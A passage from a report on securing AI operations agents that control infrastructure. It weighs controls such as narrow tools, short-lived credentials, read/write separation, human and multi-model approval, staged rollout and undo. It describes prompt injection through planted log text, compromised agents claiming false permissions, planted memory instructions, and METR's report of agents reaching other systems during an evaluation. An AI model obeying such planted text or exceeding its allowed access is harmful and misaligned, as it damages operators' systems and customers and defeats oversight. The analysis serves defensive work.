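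OSV's *CVE-2026-61459* (2026), published in July in an open database of software flaws, describes a way around that version's new safety check that again exposes the operator's credential. Versions 3.7.0 and 3.8.0 are still vulnerable, and 3.9.0 fixes the problem. The second flaw has a severity score of 9.3, which isn't directly comparable to the first flaw's score because it uses a different version of the scoring system.

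The second flaw affected the server's narrower tools, including those that read or delete a single resource. A narrow tool limits an agent only if the tool's code checks its inputs properly. GitLab's *CVE-2025-59376* (2025) describes a related problem in a different Kubernetes tool server. That server had settings to forbid changes and deletions, but a caller could bypass them because the server didn't examine the whole of a combined request.

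A stolen credential also makes recovery harder. Switching off the agent stops an attacker who can act only through the agent, but not one who has a copy of its credential. Engineers have to cancel the credential, then look for anything the attacker created with it, such as another account.

### From one agent to another

A company may let one agent investigate faults and another repair them. If the repair agent acts on the investigator's reports, the investigator can influence changes even though its own account can't make any. An attacker who plants a false explanation in a log can then reach everything the repair agent can change, without sending it a message directly. A graph of how control spreads should therefore include an arrow from the investigator to the repair agent.

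Control of one agent can also spread through a person who acts on its reports. Pasquini and colleagues noticed that agents often added true details to a false diagnosis. In one run, the agent looked up the web server's exact version and included it, although the attacker had never mentioned it. An engineer would probably find such a report more convincing, but the researchers didn't test this with people.

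Microsoft's AI red team, which attacks systems with permission to find their weaknesses, has seen control spread between agents in several ways. In June 2026, Microsoft's *Updating the taxonomy of failure modes in agentic AI systems* summarised a year of the team's tests on deployed systems. It added to its list of failures "inter-agent trust escalation", in which a compromised agent claims a false identity or greater permissions and a coordinating agent doesn't check the claim. If an agent saves a planted instruction to its memory, the instruction can also influence later sessions, even after somebody has deleted the original text.

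In several tests, the red team used outside text to achieve serious results such as data theft or lateral movement, and nobody had to do anything after starting the agent. The testers often first learned which tools an agent had by asking it. They tested real products rather than benchmark applications, which makes the findings more relevant to companies. But Microsoft doesn't say how many systems were tested or how many of these attacks involved infrastructure control tools.

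### Attacks seen in the wild

Actual attackers have used simpler methods. In May 2026, Microsoft's security researchers reported on AI applications that were open to the internet with weak or missing logins. Their data came from Defender for Cloud, a security product Microsoft sells.

The official Kubernetes installation of Mage AI, an open-source platform for processing data, made the application public without a login. Visitors could run commands through its web page, and by default these ran under a service account with the equivalent of full administrator rights over the cluster. Microsoft saw attackers exploiting this. Mage AI has since turned on authentication by default.

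These attackers found an open page with a powerful service account behind it, which gave them access to the whole cluster in one step, without having to deceive a language model. The case confirms that they got in and that the account had broad permissions, but Microsoft doesn't report how many companies they attacked or where they went next.

The same report covers possible attacks that Microsoft demonstrated on two applications. kagent, a framework for running agents on Kubernetes, includes an agent that helps operate the cluster. By default, kagent doesn't require a login, but it isn't publicly accessible. If a company exposes it, a stranger could ask the agent to start workloads with high privileges and use them to move from the cluster into the company's wider cloud environment. Microsoft's own AutoGen Studio, a tool for building agents, also has no login requirement and isn't publicly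 accessible by default. An exposed copy can reveal keys for AI services.

According to the same data, 15% of remote MCP servers allowed access to sensitive internal data and operations without a login. Microsoft found exposed servers connected to ticketing systems, staff records and private code. Such a server can be a confused deputy if it carries out every request with its own permissions, whoever sent it. The 15% figure measures exposure rather than attacks, and covers only servers visible to one company's security product, which may not represent all remote MCP servers.

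Real attackers have also tried to give agents instructions. Shah cites an incident in which somebody planted a prompt in Amazon Q Developer's code editor extension, telling the AI to delete cloud storage, shut down machines and remove user identities. Removing outsiders' words from monitoring data wouldn't have helped, because the prompt was in the agent's own software rather than in a log.

Agents can also reach other systems without an outside attacker. The independent evaluator METR reported in *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (August 2026) that OpenAI's agents did this during a cybersecurity evaluation in July 2026.

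No public report seems to describe a real attacker taking over an operations agent through its logs, but such an attack would be hard to recognise. The control plane's records would show a valid command from the agent's account, perhaps a routine downgrade during an incident. To find the cause, engineers would need to know what the agent had read before it issued the command, and they might not look if the alert had cleared.

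## Which controls limit the damage, and what do they cost?

The control plane can't determine why an agent issued a command, so most controls limit what commands can do. These controls require time or money, and some block good repairs along with bad ones.

### Before the call runs

An agent can't misuse a tool it doesn't have. Stratus, a research agent that SREGym later tested, has a filter that rejects commands that delete a whole namespace, open an interactive session or chain several commands together (Chen, Pan and colleagues, 2025, *STRATUS*). Software can check a single Kubernetes command, but not every program that a model might write in a shell. The filter also saved time, because 10.5% of the commands that Stratus wrote with GPT-4o would otherwise have hung.

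An agent with a narrow tool can still act on the wrong environment, for example by scaling the live storefront to zero instead of the staging copy. A staging-only credential would make that command fail, so the credential needs to limit the environment as well as the action. At PocketOS, limiting the action alone would have been enough.

If an attacker steals a credential that expires after 15 minutes, they have at most 15 minutes to use it. OpenAI's *Agent security in the enterprise* (2026) recommends giving each task a token, which the agent's software exchanges for short-lived credentials that each cover one resource and one action. A 15-minute limit wouldn't have helped PocketOS, where the deletion took nine seconds.

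An agent with narrow permissions can't fix a fault when the repair requires an operation it isn't allowed to perform. In Takayama's test, the database stayed unreachable because AWS's list of permitted operations didn't include restoring the missing firewall rule. After a few such failures, a team will be tempted to add permissions and may never remove them.

#### Permissions that grow unnoticed

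Dutta and Moharir (2026), in *AgentRiskBOM*, call this growth "authority drift". They propose a machine-readable inventory of each agent's tools, credentials, memory, approval rules and logs. Before each release, software compares the inventory with the previous version and flags changes such as a new tool that can delete storage. To test the software, they wrote inventories for 13 open-source agents and made 33 changes to them, including adding a tool and removing an approval step. The software identified all 33.

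The software predictably detected the changes, because each was in a field that it compares. Dutta and Moharir acknowledge that the method depends on accurate declarations. It would also have missed the new DNS updater that widened an attacker's reach in the shop, because the agent's own entry stayed the same. To catch this, the team would have to recalculate what the agent can reach whenever anybody adds a service account to that namespace.

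#### Separate agents for reading and writing

Most of an operations agent's work is reading, so the part that reads doesn't need permission to change anything. *AOI* (Yang, Chen and colleagues, March 2026) describes a system built on this principle. A planning agent decides what to do next but runs no commands on the cluster. A second agent runs read-only commands, and a third makes changes, using only commands on an approved list. A fourth shortens the output before the planner reads it.

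They tested the system on AIOpsLab, which has 86 tasks. In 13 of these the agent has to repair a fault.

| Model | Agent | All tasks | Repair tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | Stratus | 43.0% | 23.1% |
| GPT-4o-mini | AOI | 58.1% | 53.8% |
| Qwen3-14B, average of five runs | Stratus | 22.1% | 15.4% |
| Qwen3-14B, average of five runs | AOI | 38.6% | 23.1% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | The benchmark's simple agent | 57.0% | 76.9% |

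In the paper's headline comparison, AOI solved 66.3% of tasks and Stratus solved 41.9%, with a task counted as solved if any of five runs with Qwen3-14B succeeded. In production, the failed runs would have taken place on a live system.

Yang and colleagues credit the improvement to separating reading from writing. But Stratus also limits its detection and diagnosis agents to reading, so the separation can't easily explain why AOI did better. AOI's memory and its shortened output may have mattered more. Much also depends on the model. In the last row of the table, a simple agent repaired more faults with a stronger model. When the researchers trained AOI's planner and tested it on new kinds of fault, its overall success rose from 33.7% to 42.9%, but its repair rate stayed at 14.3%.

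There is still a good case for separation, but it is based on security rather than on these scores. An attacker who takes over the reading agent can't use its credential to change anything. The attacker can still influence changes through false reports, but only changes on the approved list.

#### Previews and fixed rules

Kubernetes offers a dry run, in which the control plane processes a command and returns the result without saving it. Stratus uses dry runs where it can, so that the model can correct a command before it takes effect. Dry runs catch misspelled settings and commands that the cluster would reject, but they don't predict the effect on customers. For example, a dry run of scaling the storefront to seven replicas succeeds even though seven can't handle a busy evening. A preview is also useless if nobody reads it. At DataTalks.Club, automatic approval skipped the pause for checking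 Terraform's list of planned changes.

Rules enforced outside the model can block a tool call even when no one is watching. *From AIOps Pipelines to Agentic Service Operations* (2026) describes a separate layer that checks an action's preconditions, approval and rollback conditions. If this layer is weak, a wrong diagnosis becomes an unsafe change. OpenAI advises companies to enforce such limits close to the system they protect, and never to rely on a reviewing model alone to prevent an action that must never happen.

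Fixed rules miss dangers that depend on context. For example, a rule can check that a proposal to delete database tables names a backup, but not that the backup works. The researchers He and Yu included such a rule in the set they wrote for their experiments. The rules rejected only 2.1% of safe proposals but approved 34.7% of unsafe ones.

#### Human approval

People can take context into account, but only if they read what they approve. Claude Code users had been approving 97% of permission prompts, according to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code*. In August 2026, Anthropic made "auto mode" the default for its Pro, Max, Ultra and Team plans. A model called a classifier now screens each command and does most of the reviewing that users did before.

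Most commands are probably safe, so the 97% approval rate doesn't prove that users were careless. Anthropic's test with dangerous commands is better evidence. Hyrax, a site for developers, reports that human testers caught 143 of 1,053 such commands (13.6%), while the classifier caught 937 (89%). The testers blocked about 17% early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more prompts.

Anthropic sells the product that did better, and the test was of a coding tool. An engineer who will have to repair the shop at night may read more carefully than a tester. But the testers missed most of the dangerous commands even before they could get tired, so showing people fewer prompts wouldn't solve the problem on its own. The classifier also let 116 dangerous commands through.

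The same users rejected 39% of the plans that Claude Code proposed. Some of those rejections were surely about taste, but people seem to read a plan more closely than repeated requests to run commands. An operations agent could therefore ask for approval once, listing what it will change and how to reverse it. *The CASE Framework* (Telukunta, Lilis and Baron, 2026) recommends reserving immediate approval for actions with serious consequences, so that reviewers don't approve everything without scrutiny.

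Too many permission prompts can also lead people to turn the checks off. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* mentions that some users avoided the constant clicking by choosing a setting that skips every permission check. An isolated environment is safer, but someone has to configure it for each new capability.

#### Agreement between several models

Semantic Quorum Assurance, proposed by He and Yu, would replace most human approvals with a vote among models. The agent submits the change it wants to make, the conditions that must still hold afterwards, and the evidence it has gathered. Two, four or seven other models then review the proposal, with more reviewers for riskier changes. The reviewers come from different developers and have different roles, such as security auditor or database administrator, and for some changes one reviewer can veto. A gate in the control plane applies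 the change only if the votes are sufficient and nobody has altered the proposal since.

To test a prototype, He and Yu used 500 invented proposals. The main results come from 120 unsafe and 250 safe proposals that they hadn't used to tune the system, each judged five times.

| Who checks the proposal | Unsafe proposals approved | Safe proposals rejected |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed rules | 34.7% | 2.1% |
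| The proposing model itself | 18.5% | 8.7% |
| Several copies of one model | 21.0% | 6.8% |
| Several different models | 0.3% | 3.1% |

The 0.3% is about two approvals in 600. Several copies of one model did no better than a single model, which suggests that models of the same kind make the same mistakes. But the copies were all of a compact, fast model, while the mixed group included two leading models, so some of the difference may be due to model quality. When He and Yu simulated reviewers whose errors always coincided, the mixed group approved 8.4% of unsafe proposals. An attacker might cause such shared errors by planting one convincing false explanation in a log, because all the reviewers read the same evidence.

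The median delay is small, between 1.45 and 4.12 seconds depending on risk. Wrongly rejected repairs may do more harm. If one proposal in 100 is unsafe, then out of 1,000 proposals the reviewers would stop nearly all ten unsafe ones but also reject about 31 safe ones, some of them during an outage. The idea has passed a test on invented cases, but nobody has shown that it prevents outages in a live system.

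### While the change spreads

Many companies apply a change to a small part of the system first because nobody can foresee every bad change. *The Rollback Is the Product* (paddo, 2026) describes how Amazon starts a release on one machine, continues with a small region and takes most of a week to reach everywhere. Stripe released its payment software 5,978 times in a year, and its systems automatically rolled back 1,100 of those releases. The company didn't say how many of the rollbacks were false alarms.

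In the shop, this would help with a wrong payment provider address, which passes every readiness check. If only one of the storefront's ten replicas gets the new value, about a tenth of requests use it, and software can restore the old value as soon as that replica's error rate rises.

Staged rollout has two weaknesses here. An agent repairing an outage can't wait a week, or even the six hours that the hosting company Vercel allows for each stage. If each stage lasts only a few minutes, the agent will catch wrong addresses but miss a slow memory leak. Some faults also stay hidden until the change has reached everyone. In October 2025, a valid customer configuration triggered a dormant bug and disrupted Azure Front Door, Microsoft's traffic service, for eight and a half hours, even though Microsoft had both staged rollout and a known good configuration.

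A rate limit prevents an agent from repeating a harmful action quickly. If the storefront's caches need ten minutes to fill, a limit of one restart per 15 minutes would stop the agent from emptying them before they refill. A rate limit wouldn't have helped PocketOS, because a single call did the damage. Nobody seems to have tested such limits on their own with operations agents.

An automatic stop ends the agent's work when errors rise or the agent exceeds a limit. OpenAI warns that engineers must also revoke the agent's credentials, and that revoking them doesn't by itself end work already under way. A stop can also do harm if it interrupts a change partway through. If the agent has removed a DNS record but hasn't yet created its replacement, the name stays missing until a person steps in.

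#### Autonomy that depends on an error budget

Reliability engineers often use an *error budget*, the amount of failure that a service may have in a given period. Telukunta and colleagues extend this to an agent's decisions:

B = (1 − SLO) × N

N is the number of decisions, and SLO, the service-level objective, is the share that should be good. If the shop expects 99.5% of 2,000 decisions a month to be good, the budget is ten bad ones. The agent's autonomy depends on how much of the budget remains. It might restart services freely at first, need approval after the seventh bad decision, and have read-only access after the tenth.

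The rule would respond to an agent that slowly gets worse, for instance after somebody changes its model. It would do little against a rare disaster, because the budget is full until the first one happens. The formula also counts a deleted database and a pointless restart as one bad decision each, unless the team gives them different weights. Somebody also has to recognise the bad decisions, which is hard when the alert has cleared. The three studies in *The CASE Framework* examine reported failures, available tools and the maturity of public deployments, and none tests whether this rule reduces outages.

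### Undoing a failed repair

When a bad change gets through anyway, the remaining option is to reverse it. Stratus has a rule for this, called *transactional no-regression*. It depends on a number for how badly the system is doing:

μ = w₁·A + w₂·V + w₃·L

A is the number of active alerts, V is the number of broken service commitments, and L is the number of unhealthy machines. The weights w₁, w₂ and w₃ are positive, and a complete crash counts as infinitely bad. The repair then goes as follows.

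1. The repair agent takes a lock, so that no other agent in Stratus can change the system.
2. It records the current state and the current μ.
3. It runs its plan, which may contain at most 20 commands.
4. It measures μ again. If the system hasn't crashed and μ is no higher than before, the changes stay.
5. Otherwise an undo agent reverses the commands, starting with the last, and the repair agent can try another plan.

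μ is therefore never higher after an attempt than it was when Stratus found the fault, because the undo agent restores the earlier state if an attempt raises μ. Chen and colleagues state three assumptions behind this: only one agent changes the system at a time, undo restores the earlier state exactly, and every attempt has a limited length. To meet the second assumption, Stratus refuses any action that can't be undone or replaces it with one that can. For example, it moves a file to a backup volume instead of deleting it.

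The guarantee covers the system only between attempts. In one of the paper's examples, an agent scales a service to zero, installs a bad version and scales it up again. μ rises from 15 to 24 and then to 30 before the undo brings it back to 15. The paper calls the values in between "hidden" because other agents don't see them, but customers would still see the effects.

The rule also can't protect anything that μ leaves out. If an agent runs checkout under the deployment software's account, the alert clears and μ falls, but the dangerous permission stays. μ also leaves out deleted backups and whether AppArmor has been switched off. And if traffic rises during a good repair, μ may rise too, and the undo agent will then reverse the repair.

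#### What undo added in tests

Chen and colleagues compared the full system with versions that couldn't undo or couldn't try again. All of them used GPT-4o.

| Version of Stratus | Repaired on AIOpsLab (13 problems) | Average time on AIOpsLab | Repaired on ITBench (18 problems) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Undo and retry | 9 (69.2%) | 13.5 minutes | 9 (50.0%) |
| Retry without undo | 3 (23.1%) | 20.4 minutes | 9 (50.0%) |
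| A single attempt | 2 (15.4%) | 1.2 minutes | 2 (11.1%) |

On AIOpsLab, Stratus solved only one more problem by retrying without undo than it did in a single attempt. Undoing failed repairs before retrying let it solve another six. Failed repairs apparently left the system in a state from which the next attempt could rarely succeed. Undo made no difference on ITBench, where Stratus could clear the alerts in eight problems by restarting replicas. Clark and colleagues later closed this loophole in SREGym.

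Thirteen problems is a small sample, and changing only the randomness of the model's output moved the success rate on AIOpsLab between 33% and 69%, with no steady trend. A gap of six problems is still unlikely to be pure chance. Better models may gain less from undo because they need fewer attempts. On SREGym, Claude Code didn't follow this rule but did about as well as Stratus or better with the same model. The best reason to use undo is to limit the harm from failed attempts, which neither benchmark measured.

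#### Undo and the five kinds of tool

*Four conditions for composing plugin-based agents without a host agents* (2026) cites a theory that sorts actions into four grades: idempotent (repeating the action changes nothing further), reversible, compensable (a second action can make up for the first) and irreversible. The five kinds of infrastructure control tool fit these grades less neatly than one might expect from a list of commands.

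A configuration edit is the easiest change to undo because the old value can be saved and restored, although restoring it may restart the service again. If the agent also changed the declared state, it has to reverse that too, or the next deployment will bring the edit back.

Reversing a change to the number of replicas restores the setting but may not undo the effects of the change. If a cut from ten replicas to seven has started a retry storm, going back to ten doesn't end it. An undo can also conflict with the autoscaler, which Stratus's lock doesn't cover. If the agent cuts the storefront from ten replicas to seven and the autoscaler then raises it to 12, an undo that restores ten would remove two replicas that the shop needs. *Tracking State Footprints* (2026) describes the general problem that when several agents write to the same system, reversing one agent's work must not reverse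 another's. The paper proposes labelling every change with the task that made it, but presents this as a research plan.

A restart cannot be undone, and Stratus may measure its effect too early. If μ is higher after the restart because the caches are empty, Stratus will count the attempt as a failure, even though the service might only need time.

Undoing a change to a DNS record corrects the source but not the cached copies. Caching can also keep the mistake from showing up in μ, in which case Stratus would keep the wrong record. Forwarding visitors from the wrong address, where possible, compensates for the change but doesn't reverse it.

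Revoking a public certificate is irreversible, so Stratus's rule would require it to refuse. Refusing is right during routine cleanup but wrong when somebody has stolen the key. The team should install and check the replacement everywhere before revoking the old certificate, unless an attacker is already using the key.

Software that corrects mistakes after the agent finishes can repair the final state, but it can't prevent unsafe operations during the run. When *Agent System Operations* (2026) tested such software, the share of runs without an unsafe operation stayed at 50.0%.

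### What caution costs

Controls can also hurt customers when they make a repair wait for a person to wake up, find a laptop and read the evidence. *Advancements in Cloud-Native Systems* (2026) collects reports from companies that use agents in production. KRCA cut diagnosis time by 77.3% over six months. XiHe helped with more than 3,000 incidents in a year and cut the time to find the cause by 25.8%. DualLane, which also carries out plans, took a median of 4.2 seconds to do so, and 7.1% of its results contained errors that the agent caused.

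Each of these figures comes from the operator that built the agent, and the first two concern diagnosis, which a read-only agent can do. They still show that the time saved can be large.

A rough calculation shows how rare serious outages have to be for an agent to be worthwhile. Suppose it saves s = 30 minutes in p = 60% of incidents and otherwise changes nothing. On average, it saves 18 minutes per incident. If it sometimes causes an outage of L = 13 hours, the reported length of the Kiro outage, the gain disappears when there is one such outage for every N incidents:

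N = L / (p × s) = 780 / (0.6 × 30) ≈ 43

These inputs are illustrative, and the answer changes a lot with them.

| Change to the inputs | Average saving per incident | Incidents per outage at break-even |
|---|---|---|
| None | 18 minutes | 43 |
| The agent saves 10 minutes instead of 30 | 6 minutes | 130 |
| The agent helps in 30% of incidents | 9 minutes | 87 |
| The outage lasts two hours | 18 minutes | 7 |
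| Ordinary incidents affect a tenth of customers, the outage all of them | 1.8 minutes | 433 |

Fast recovery matters as much as prevention. A team that can reverse an outage in two hours can tolerate more than six times as many outages as a team that needs 13 hours. The last row also illustrates that some minutes do more harm than others, since many ordinary incidents slow a service down for some customers, while a deleted database stops it for everyone. The formula leaves out lost data, which would make the comparison worse still.

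The same numbers help to judge whether approval saves time. He and Yu assume that a typical request waits 12 minutes for an on-call engineer, though they didn't measure this. If the agent waits that long in the 60% of incidents where it helps, it loses 7.2 minutes per incident on average. At the break-even point, outages lose 18 minutes per incident. A reviewer who caught 13.6% of the calls that cause them, as Anthropic's testers did with dangerous commands, would save about 2.4 of those minutes, less than the time lost to waiting. A reviewer who caught 89% would save 16. In this example, approving calls out of habit is therefore worse than having no approval step, while careful approval saves much more time than it takes.

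A short trial can't show whether an agent's outage rate is above or below the break-even point. An agent that causes an outage in one of every 43 incidents has a 63% chance of handling the first 20 without causing one. A team would need about 130 incidents without an outage it caused to rule out that rate with 95% confidence. Bilal and colleagues propose tying each level of autonomy to its own tools, evidence, checks and rollback duties. Under this scheme, a team can gather those 130 incidents on restarts and small configuration edits before it lets the agent make permanent changes.

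Attentive reviewers are scarce, so approvals should go mainly to calls that nobody can quickly reverse.

| Tool | Before it runs | While it runs | Afterwards | What supports this |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Restart a service | A tool that can only do rolling restarts, with no approval if there is spare capacity | A few replicas at a time, with a pause until caches fill | Check customers' requests as well as the alert. There is nothing to undo | Kubernetes' documented behaviour. Limits on repeated restarts are untested |
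| Change the number of replicas | Fixed minimum and maximum, and approval for zero in production | Small steps | Restore the old number unless an autoscaler has changed it. Reduce retries if the overload continues | Stratus's undo tests in part. The limits rest on reasoning |
| Edit configuration | A credential for one environment, a preview, and several different models or a person for security settings | One replica first, with automatic rollback | Restore the saved value, and make the declared state match | The best-supported row: undo tests on AIOpsLab, staged rollout at large companies, and model votes on invented cases |
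| Update a DNS record | Approval of the exact record, a short time-to-live set in advance, and a check that the old value is still current | Replace the record in one step, without a gap | Correct the source, forward visitors if possible, and wait for copies to expire | DNS standards and the DynamoDB outage. No test with agents |
| Revoke a certificate | No permission by default. A person approves after checking that the replacement works everywhere, or at once if the key is stolen | One certificate at a time | Issue and install another. There is no undo | The rules for certificate authorities. No test with agents |
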